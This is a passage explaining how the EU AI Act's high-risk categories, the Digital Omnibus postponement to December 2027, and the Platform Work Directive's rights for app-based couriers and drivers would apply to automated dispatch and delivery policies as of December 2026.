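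### EU rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and credit. It doesn't list ordinary stock control, but it does list safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A policy that controls hydrogen deliveries to homes could therefore count as high-risk if the safety of the heating supply depended on it.

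The Act's employment category covers systems that assign tasks based on a person's behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers. A dispatch system that assigns jobs only by which courier is closest is probably not covered, but one that uses a driver's past acceptance rate, as DiDi's does, probably would be if a company used it in the EU.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports, and the delay includes AI used in employment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Meanwhile, existing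 law still applies, including EU data-protection rules on fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

The Platform Work Directive deals more directly with couriers and drivers who find work through apps. About 43 million people in the EU work this way (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). The directive gives them the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It also forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers, which could apply to a dispatch policy that rewards speed. It does not cover warehouse employees whose employer is not a platform.

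Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that four of the 27 did so in time. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. In the other 23 countries, workers generally can't enforce the directive's new rights against a private platform until national law includes them.
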